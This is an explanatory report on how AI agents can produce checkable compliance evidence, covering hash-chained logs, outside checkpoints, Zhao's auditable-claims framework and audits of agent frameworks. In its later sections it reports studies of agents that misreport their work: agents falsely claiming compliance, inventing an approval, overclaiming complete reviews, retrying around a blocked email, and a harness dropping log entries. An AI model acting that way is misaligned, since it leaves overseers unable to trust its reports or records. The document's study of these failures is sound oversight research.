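# AI agents that prove their own compliance as they act, compared with auditing afterwards

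## Agents, policies, records and audits

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act through tools, for example to send an email, change a file or make a payment. An organisation that deploys an agent normally sets rules for it, and may later have to show a customer, a regulator or a court that the agent followed them. One way is a post-hoc audit, in which someone reconstructs the agent's actions once the run has ended and judges whether they complied. Another is to produce evidence while the agent is acting, in a form that a program can check against a stated policy. In this context, such evidence is usually called a compliance proof. The term covers both a signed log entry and a formal mathematical proof that an action obeys a rule, though the two establish very different things.

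### The parties

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called the harness turns some of that text into action. It runs the model, picks out the model's requests, carries them out and feeds the results back for the next step. Each request is known as a tool call. For example, a call to send an email contains the tool's name and arguments such as the recipient's address and the attachment. In most systems the harness also writes the log of the run, so the same software carries out the actions and records them.

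The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. A gateway is a component that the agent's actions must pass through and that the agent does not control. A company's mail server can serve as a gateway. The verifier is the person or program that checks a compliance proof, and the auditor is the person who examines a run after it has ended.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructed a teaching case that involves most of these parties. A firm deploys a document agent that may read one folder of case papers, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy P-7 requires a grant to cover every email with an attachment that goes to an outside address. A grant is a permission issued and recorded by an authorization server that the agent does not control. It must name the recipient and the hash of the attached file (a short fingerprint, explained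 below), and a signed-in person must approve it before the email leaves. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them together.

In this set-up, the agent logs its tool calls, the authorization server logs its grants, and the mail gateway logs its deliveries. Zhao invented example records for it, without running an agent. In them, the agent sends an email under grant g-5531 on 4 March 2026. The server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with a matching hash that it computed itself. The email complied with P-7.

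P-7 is a structural policy, meaning that a checker can decide from recorded fields whether an action complies. Many rules that firms care about are semantic, so compliance depends on what the content means. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. Comparing recipients and hashes can't show whether an agent followed that rule. The distinction matters even in the email case, because an email can satisfy P-7 when the person approved the wrong file.

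### Hashes and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if someone swaps a page of the attachment after the person has approved it, the gateway will compute a different hash and the grant will no longer match.

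A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key over exactly that message. The authorization server in Zhao's case signs its grants. If someone changes the recipient's address in a copy of grant g-5531, the check fails.

Hashes can also link the entries of a log into a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits the fifth entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the sixth. To hide the edit, the forger must recompute every later entry. A forger who holds the whole log can do this undetected unless another party has kept a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint.

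Signatures and hash chains do not show that a record is true. A signature over a false statement verifies just as well as one over a true statement, and a hash chain over a log with a missing entry verifies if the entry was missing from the start. Integrity, which means that the record has not changed since someone wrote it, is therefore different from completeness, which means that everything that happened is in the record. Completeness is much harder to achieve.

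### Who is the "self" in self-auditing?

The phrase "an agent audits itself" doesn't specify which part of the system produces the evidence, and the value of the evidence depends on which part does.

The model itself is the weakest candidate for trust. In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), language-model agents write machine-checked proofs about the timing of real-time software. The system does not accept an agent's declaration that a proof is complete, or even a successful compilation, because the agent may have cheated. A separate step checks that the agent has left the statement to be proved unchanged and that the proof establishes it. This independent check still requires trust, but in fewer and better-known components, including the proof checker's kernel, a compiler, a set of libraries and an auditing script that has not yet been formally verified. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) takes a similar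 approach to an AI companion's description of itself. It checks each of the companion's claims against user judgements, write logs and deployed source code, and marks the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved.

The harness is better placed, since it handles the actual tool calls. But Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. If the harness drops an entry, through a bug or by design, the auditor has no other record to compare the log with. A cryptographic seal that the harness computes over its own log does not help because, as noted above, it protects whatever the harness wrote.

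A gateway gives stronger evidence because a fault in the agent or its harness cannot alter what the gateway writes. However, it can record only what passes through it. A mail gateway can log that a file went to an address, but not what the agent read beforehand or what the person who approved the grant understood.

The operator may well run all of these, so whether a record counts as independent depends on whom its reader distrusts. In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department the delivery log. Zhao treats both as independent of the audited party, which he defines as the agent and the team that runs it. That seems right when the firm is checking one of its own teams, but less so for an outside customer or regulator, who may distrust the whole firm and would be relying on it for all three records.

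*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outcomes and reasoning traces. It leaves it to the organisations that deploy the agent to make the logs tamper-evident and protect them. Those organisations would then be in charge of the evidence about conduct for which they are themselves responsible.

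### Blocking, monitoring, recording and proving

Discussions of agent safety often fail to distinguish four things that software can do about an action. Suppose the document agent tries to email a file without a grant. Blocking means that the gateway does not deliver the email. Monitoring means that a person or program watches the agent's activity and raises an alarm, possibly after the email has gone. Recording means writing an entry that others can read later. Proving means using recorded facts to show that an action complied with a policy, in steps that a verifier can repeat.

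Any of these can happen without the others. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email is blocked by a policy check; the agent then tries again with changed content, and a person approves the second attempt. The block worked, but if the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from a retry that worked around the policy. Similarly, a monitoring dashboard that displays prompts and tool names without approvals may be very useful to an engineer, but it cannot show whether an email met P-7.

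One component can also do several of these jobs. Aegis, a firewall from Nian and colleagues, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. The group reports that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The test set is small and the group was testing its own tool, so these results are better evidence that such a component is practical than that it would stop a determined attacker.

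The same group distinguishes auditing from auditability. Auditing means reconstructing a system's behaviour and judging it, and a system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for that to succeed. Compliance proofs collected during a run add to this evidence, but the operator may still want an audit afterwards.

### Where the idea comes from

Accountants faced a version of this problem decades ago, when companies moved their books into large databases and periodic inspection of paper records no longer made sense. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper's 1991 work on auditing online systems is the usual reference for continuous auditing, in which software tests a company's records while the business is running. An earlier Bell Labs paper, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), presents the method as a response to the difficulty of auditing large database systems and contrasts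 it with traditional audits. Continuous auditing changed when records are checked but did not by itself change who writes them.

Cryptographers worked on the records. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that keeps a log and that an attacker may one day capture. The conference version of the previous year, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the same method step by step. The machine starts with a secret key A₀, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. Leaving aside the encryption of the entries, logging entry j takes three operations:

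- The machine computes a running hash, Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ), which ties the entry to everything before it.
- It computes a keyed checksum over Yⱼ, which only a holder of the current key Aⱼ can produce.
- It replaces the key with Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ) and erases the old one.

An attacker who captures the machine after entry t finds the key Aₜ₊₁ but cannot recover the earlier keys, because nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. The attacker therefore cannot rewrite the earlier entries without detection. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and check the whole log.

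Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no method of this kind can stop an attacker from deleting log entries; it can only make the deletion detectable. Nor can it protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what is logged. This second limit is a problem for AI agents because the scheme assumes that the log is accurate until the takeover, whereas a harness designed to omit certain tool calls produces an incomplete log from the start.

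*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) dropped the assumption that the logger starts out honest. Clients send events to a log server that nobody trusts. After each event, the server publishes a signed commitment to the entire log so far, and auditors can demand proof that a given event is in the log, or that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. The server stores the events as the leaves of a tree in which each higher node holds a hash of the two nodes below it, so a proof needs only the hashes alongside one path from leaf to root. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that a proof that an event is present takes 3 kilobytes, while a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, pointed out on a cryptography mailing list that the same family of hash trees underlies Certificate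 Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to identify themselves.

Their design detects tampering only if someone audits the log, and its guarantee covers an event only once a client has correctly submitted it. In a typical agent system, the harness is both the client that reports events and the server that stores them, so the scheme doesn't cover actions the harness never reports. A separate tradition, proof-carrying code, attached checkable safety proofs to programs before they ran.

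### Why interest grew in 2025 and 2026

When language models mostly drafted text, a person could check the output before it had any effect. *Proof of Execution* (2026) starts from the observation that agents increasingly carry out actions they used to only recommend. When an agent calls tools and makes lasting changes without a person checking each step, a correct-looking final result does not show that the agent complied, because any step may have been unauthorised.

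Some evidence suggests that human checking was patchy even while people were still involved. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording evidence about AI software engineering, draws on a collection of working episodes that each had a human at the end. About one in four of the episodes that changed code still ended unverified. This figure comes from one collection of programming work and can't safely be applied to payments or legal correspondence, but it suggests that a firm cannot assume somebody checked. An agent that runs for hours, and merges and deploys code without approval at each step, also removes the person who might have checked its work.

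FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published an annual oversight report in December 2025 that for the first time set out considerations on supervision and recordkeeping for agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event logging. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, or who should write them.

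## What makes a compliance claim checkable

Records can settle a claim about an agent only if the claim is specific enough for a record to count for or against it. "Our agent is safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify a rule, a period or a set of actions. Two auditors could read every log the firm kept and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, and more logging would not settle the disagreement.

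### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each
- the decision rule for getting from those records to a verdict

The firm with the document agent states that "a person approves every external email". This claim doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer, though it sounds much more precise than "our agent is safe". Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The auditor will use the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

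The rewritten claim is weaker than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, lets one approval cover a batch of documents, and applies to only one version of P-7. A customer would probably not guess these limits from the original, which is a good reason to publish the rewritten version.

The firm has to fix these elements in advance because the choice of measure can decide the result. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for accountants who check other people's statements, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count the complaints that a company resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases over three months, and they could reach different results about the same company. An operator that chose its policy version after seeing the logs could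 similarly influence the result.

Other common claims need different records. To check "the deployed agent is the one we documented", the auditor compares identifiers in the run record with those of the documented model, tool definitions and approval controls. To check "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", the auditor verifies the signatures and the hash chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, then compares the log with a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the auditor cannot establish that nobody could ever tamper with the log.

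Next to each claim, Zhao lists what it does not establish. For the email claim, the list includes what the approver understood and who bears legal responsibility. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which draws on Zhao's analysis, describes Brömme's related proposal to state such limits in the claim itself. This seems sensible, since readers are likely to take "a person approved it" to mean that the person understood it.

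### Three verdicts

A claim that every action in some set met a policy can receive one of three verdicts.

The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that at least one action in the set happened and broke the policy. Often the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant. The record that should contain the grant must then be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the grant may exist without a log entry.

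The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in the set and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

An auditable claim can still turn out to be undecidable, as the March claim could if the firm lost its grant log. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, so it cannot receive any verdict, even "undecidable".

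### The five dimensions of auditability

Zhao's definition deals with claims about many actions. It builds on the Auditable Agents framework, in which Nian and colleagues asked what an auditor needs in order to judge a single action. They write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding (comply or violate), r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each part of the result depends on a different property of the system, which gives five dimensions.

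| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Share of policies that the record can decide |
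| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can the auditor trust the record? | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

Some dimensions need two measures because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a log might contain an entry for every database call but leave out the queries and the data they returned. It covers every action, but an auditor could not reconstruct any of them. Similarly, a log that shows nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

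Attribution tends to fail when agents delegate. Suppose agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can see that B made the request but not that A's task led to it.

A run counts as auditable for a given set of policies if all the main measures reach the thresholds chosen for the deployment. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing these thresholds. They argue that there are exactly five dimensions because each part of V needs one and each can fail while the others hold. This shows that the five follow from V, but not that V captures everything an audit should find. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness.

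The first measure in the table, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, is also difficult to calculate in practice, because an auditor who has only the agent's log does not know how many relevant actions there were.

### How one missing field can make policies undecidable

Every structural policy requires certain log fields. Nian and colleagues prove that if one of those fields is missing from every log entry that bears on the policy, the policy is undecidable, however many entries there are.

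P-7, for instance, requires the recipient's address. If no log contains it, an auditor cannot tell whether any email matched its grant, or check any other rule that depends on the recipient, such as a ban on emailing competitors. The proof takes one line, because the framework treats a policy as decidable only if the record contains every field the policy requires. The group says the result is not deep but has large consequences.

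The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft on managing the identities of AI agents. Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would not be enough to settle P-7.

The proposition slightly overstates the effect of a missing field. When a rule sets several conditions, as P-7 does, an auditor can never confirm compliance without the missing field but can still detect some violations. Suppose the logs lack attachment hashes, but a complete grant log contains no grant for a certain recipient. Any email to that recipient violated P-7, whatever file was attached.

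### The email example under five sets of evidence

Zhao evaluates the March claim under five states of the evidence. He constructed the records for teaching, so they illustrate how the verdicts work and are not evidence about how agents behave.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lists the email tool, sets no limit on the recipient's domain and includes an approval step. The auditor can tell that the agent can email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration contains no record of emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

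Three matching records can settle the status of one email, as they did for the one the agent sent under grant g-5531 on 4 March. The claim about all of March stays open until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

Two days later, the agent emails a file to press@example.net. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under a user's account, but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the hashes match. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. The email therefore broke P-7, which requires a grant, even though the user may well have meant to send it. This alone contradicts the March claim. The log entry establishes only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation. Under the internet draft, too, confirmations of this kind do not in themselves amount to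 authorization.

For another email, the agent's log again names no grant. It also lacks the correlation identifier, a label that lets an auditor match entries about the same action across different logs. This time, the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The email's status is undecidable, and Zhao would report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

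In the last state, a signed, hash-chained agent log passes every check but lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no matching grant for the fourth email, but its status under the March claim is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

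The fourth email and the one to press@example.net received different verdicts, but in both cases the gateway logged a delivery for which the server holds no grant. Only the email to press@example.net also appears in the agent's own log. Without that entry, the auditor could not have ruled out a person using the shared account, and the verdict would have been undecidable. Losing the grant log would have had the same effect. A firm can therefore turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one by keeping worse records. Zhao reduces this advantage by reporting lost logs as failures in their own right. He also advises that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would reduce it further.

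### The same-records lemma

Zhao also proves that missing evidence must sometimes lead to an undecidable verdict. In the proof, a "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A decision rule can use only the records. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim is false.

If a compliance claim is true in one world and false in another, but both worlds leave the same records, a rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

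For example, suppose an agent sends only emails a and b, both with valid grants. In a second case, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. If an independent gateway logs c, its entry shows that c was sent, and a complete grant log with no grant covering c shows that it was unauthorized.

### What support requires

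The argument holds for any number of emails. If, whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more email in breach of P-7 without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, then no sound rule can ever support the claim. If the claim is false, a sound rule cannot support it. If the claim is true, one extra email, sent without a grant and left out of the agent's log, would make it false without changing the records, so the lemma applies.

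Under Zhao's condition on coverage, an auditor who wants to support a compliance claim needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. An email gateway's log can provide this evidence if every relevant email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent can send mail by another route, an unrecorded violation is possible even when the agent's log is signed.

By the same reasoning, an approval has to appear in a record that the agent and its team do not write, with enough detail to match it to what the agent did. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. For one email, perhaps only the agent's interface recorded the approval, or the server logged that someone approved sending an email but not the address. The same independent records could then exist even if nobody had approved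 sending that email to that address, so no sound rule can support the claim that the agent complied.

A person can approve a defined batch of actions in one grant instead of approving each action separately, and an auditor can still check that grant. Zhao suggests that approving actions one at a time may invite automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

A claim is much easier to refute than to support. Suppose the claim is that an agent had a grant for every email with an attachment it sent in March, and it sent 400 of them. An auditor must match all 400 to grants to support the claim, but can refute it by finding one that has no grant in a complete grant log.

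### When the assumptions fail

These proofs depend on three assumptions. First, the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records, but they never log an action that did not happen. Second, independent systems, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent and its team cannot alter or forge those records. Third, when the authorization server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

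If the independent writers make mistakes, an auditor may support a false claim, as could happen when a gateway fails to record a delivery, or contradict a true one, as could happen when a server fails to record a grant. In Zhao's example, the firm lost an hour of the server's log in the same month that it relied on that log to show a grant did not exist. An auditor would want separate evidence that the rest of the log was complete.

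The assumption that the agent's side never records actions that didn't happen may also fail, even without any intent to deceive. For example, a harness might log an email as sent just before the mail server rejects it. If the assumption fails, the agent's log alone can't show that the agent acted, and contradicting a compliance claim would require independent evidence both that the email went out and that the agent sent it.

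An agent that works inside a user's browser might also be able to press the approval button in the user's session. P-7 excludes grants an agent obtains on its own behalf, but the server would log the same approval whether the user or the agent pressed the button. By the same-records lemma, an auditor with only that log could not tell whether a person had approved the email.

None of the three logs is independent for a customer who distrusts the whole firm. The firm therefore needs a record from outside the firm to support its March claim to that customer, according to the coverage argument.

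The lemma also doesn't account for probability. One possible world, however far-fetched, is enough to block support. This is the right standard for a proof, but it is stricter than the standards people use for most decisions and professional auditors use in their work.

### What the method borrows from accounting

Zhao adapts the definition of an auditable claim from ISAE 3000. Under that standard, an accountant may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the accountant expects to obtain the necessary evidence. If either condition is not met and nobody can fix the problem, the accountant must decline unless the law requires the work. In Zhao's definition, the criteria are the policy and its version, the subject matter is the actions and period, and the evidence is the records.

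The three verdicts have rough counterparts in the same standard. An accountant gives an unmodified conclusion when satisfied with a statement, gives an adverse one when its errors are serious and widespread, and may disclaim a conclusion when there is too little evidence. Even when evidence is limited, IAASB requires the accountant to describe any material misstatement they know about. Zhao's result for March has a similar form, since one email contradicts the claim and two others remain undecidable.

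A second borrowed idea comes from IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), a standard on assessing the risk of misstatement. It distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events really happened, from completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was. Auditors test the two in opposite directions, according to guidance for accountancy students from ACCA, a professional body. To test whether recorded sales occurred, they start from the ledger and look for the invoice, dispatch note and order behind each entry. To test completeness, they start from customer orders and check that each resulting sale reached the ledger.

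Similarly, tracing each entry in the document agent's log to a delivery at the gateway shows whether the logged emails went out. An auditor would find the fourth email only by starting from the gateway's deliveries and looking for each one in the log.

Zhao leaves out three parts of professional assurance: materiality, sampling and auditor independence. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Without a materiality threshold, one email out of thousands sent without a grant contradicts the claim just as hundreds would.

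Accountants also test selected items, and the IAASB accepts that eliminating all risk of a wrong conclusion is very rarely possible or worth the cost. Zhao's verdict of "supported" requires evidence about every email, so it is stronger than an accountant's unmodified conclusion and harder to reach. Checking every email may be less of a burden than it sounds, because a program can compare two complete logs with little computation once both exist.

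The definition identifies who writes each record but does not require the person who judges the records to be independent. Zhao does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions.

Nobody has yet reported a test of the method. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing what is left. The test would measure how long each check takes and how often it gives the correct verdict, including a correct "undecidable".

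## Self-reports, signed logs and independent records

The coverage argument shows that an auditor cannot use the agent's own records to support a compliance claim if those records could have missed a violation. It does not establish how often such records are wrong in practice or whether a careful reader could tell. Researchers have tested this for the agent's own statement that it complied, the log its harness writes, and records that someone else keeps.

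### What agents report after breaking a rule

An agent's final report is the easiest evidence of compliance to collect. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents write in this report after breaking a rule. It contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacks a signature. The person who set the task is away, so an agent that respects the rule has to stop and report that the work is incomplete. To determine whether the agent broke the rule, a program checks what happened to the payment or other protected item, without using the agent's report.

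The group ran twelve open models and had another language model classify the final reports from 178 runs that ended in a violation. Sixty of the reports claimed compliance, 49 described the action without calling it a violation, and two left the action out. The other 67 disclosed the violation, usually with a justification. The group picked cases in which a model broke the rule only when the harness kept prompting it to finish, so these runs are not a random sample of violations.

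In 87 of 98 sampled violations of rules in internal documents, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before acting. In one run, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported it as a draft awaiting sign-off. In another, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B needed the finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It added a note that he had approved the return by email, submitted the return and reported the approval as fact, though nobody had approved the return. A complete and accurate log of that run could still contain the invented approval, which is why P-7 accepts approvals only from the authorization server.

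The rate of false reports varies widely between tests. *The Agent Knew* (2026) looked at agents that had read the decisive fact and broke the rule anyway. Afterwards, 5% of reports were false for Gemma 4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen 3.8 and 71% for Muse. In the sample from Lee and colleagues, the two gpt-oss models claimed compliance in 16 of 40 reports. An operator therefore can't apply one benchmark's error rate to its own agent. Showing agents an accurate log of their activity before they report helps only a little. It lowered the rate of false reports from 80% to 71% when agents had asked for permission only after acting.

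Agents also misreport their work when no rule obstructs them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection and describe what they had covered. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they covered every file. The researchers chose large, tangled collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates describe demanding work.

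*AutoformBench* (2026) found much more accurate self-reports. Its agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Of 2,969 final reports of success or failure, 2,959 agreed with an independent grader, and the other ten falsely claimed success. One plausible reason is that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so an agent is unlikely to misjudge its own work. If so, self-reports are most reliable on tasks where an auditor has little need for them because a program can check the result.

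### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to give better self-reports. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task is not penalised for admitting it.

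In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count the words reliably, so it labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)". In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, who compare a confession to an anonymous tip line. The model can earn a reward for reporting its own misconduct and still keep any reward the misconduct earned.

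OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied, so it may not be comparable with the much higher rates of false reporting above. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, a figure of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

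In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining missed violations to confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. A model that misreads a policy can therefore give an auditor a sincere but incorrect report.

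*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that if a model reports no problems, or confesses only to something trivial, the judge will find the confession as hard to check as the original answer. Training may then reward a false report of no problems as readily as a true one.

An auditor can still make some use of confessions. If the agent admits to sending an email without a grant, the auditor can look up that email in the gateway's records and the grant log. But a statement that no violation occurred can't support a compliance claim, because a model that overlooked its own violation would write the same thing. OpenAI presents confessions as a monitoring tool and its results as a small-scale proof of concept.

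### A hash chain with three entries

A log that the harness writes during the run does not depend on the model's later account of itself. Suppose the harness logs three actions by the document agent:

- e₁: read contract.pdf
- e₂: emailed contract.pdf to press@example.net
- e₃: saved summary.docx

The first entry in a chain has no predecessor, so the harness hashes it with a fixed starting value. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

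- h₁ = H(start, e₁) = a41f
- h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) = 7c09
- h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) = e3d2

An auditor verifies the log by repeating the three calculations and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

Suppose someone later changes the recipient in e₂ to the firm's outside lawyer. The auditor gets 51be for the second entry, but the log has 7c09, so the check fails. If the editor also replaces 7c09 with 51be, the check fails at the third entry instead, because hashing 51be with e₃ does not give the logged e3d2.

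Now suppose the harness never logs the email. The saved summary becomes the second entry, and the harness hashes it with a41f to get 9d60. The log has two entries and both pass. Sequence numbers would not help, because the harness would give the summary number 2.

A chain also doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. They could change the recipient in e₂, store 51be as the second hash and recompute the third as b8c7, and the altered log would pass every check. Signatures prevent this only if the forger lacks the signing key, so a harness that holds the key can alter the log and sign the new version.

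Finally, a hash chain protects only the fields included in the hash. Dai and colleagues built a chained ledger that hashes each entry's writer, position and content, but not its time. They note that the fix is tiny and that only the operator could change a time in their design. The gap would still matter for P-7, because an auditor has to compare the time of an approval in one log with the time of a delivery in another.

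### What an outside witness adds

After the third entry, the harness could send the number of entries and the latest hash, (3, e3d2), to a witness outside the firm. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, only to store the pair and give it to the auditor later.

The rewritten log now fails because its third hash is b8c7, not e3d2. If someone deletes the last entry, the remaining two still form a valid chain, but the log fails because the witness has a count of three. When the log has grown to fifty entries, the auditor still knows from the count to compare e3d2 with the third entry's hash.

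The witness can't detect the email that the harness never logged, because the harness would have sent (2, 9d60), which matches the incomplete log. It also can't detect a false entry that was already in the log when the harness sent the checkpoint. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten undetected, so a firm that sends a checkpoint every hour leaves up to an hour of its log exposed.

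In Zhao's March example, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so a customer who distrusts the firm can't rule out that it rewrote the whole log before handing it over. Zhao's worksheet for the case lists an outside checkpoint among the next steps.

### What the log formats require

The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identities requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Under the draft, the records should also let an auditor reconstruct the agent's behaviour and its authorization after the run. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint can meet the tamper-evidence requirement, but it cannot supply missing events. The draft also lets each deployment choose its own policy model and compliance criteria, so two firms could both follow it and keep logs that auditors can use to settle different claims.

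Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their integrity scale because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. The ranking is sensible for protection against later changes, but it doesn't account for who wrote the log or what the writer left out.

Aegis records more than the draft's minimum fields, which omit the arguments of a tool call. For each call, it logs the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision.

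Other designs protect different events or leave the protection optional. Nian and colleagues discuss a hash-chained audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues (2026) that records the actor behind each event. It covers model lifecycle events, such as the start of fine-tuning or the completion of a deployment, but not an agent's tool calls. Dapr, a runtime for distributed applications, added tamper detection for its workflow histories in June 2026, but Dai and colleagues note that it is off by default.

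### One writer in sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of the sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log that the runtime writes itself, in one case with a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log.

A language model judged each framework and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found none that passed. Human annotators rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample includes widely used tools such as Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but it covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code. Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer commits in the previous year.

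The group then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies its own log. They modified aider, an open-source coding tool, to leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs. In another 14, the modified tool added a statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it exposed neither kind of falsification, as expected from the three-entry example.

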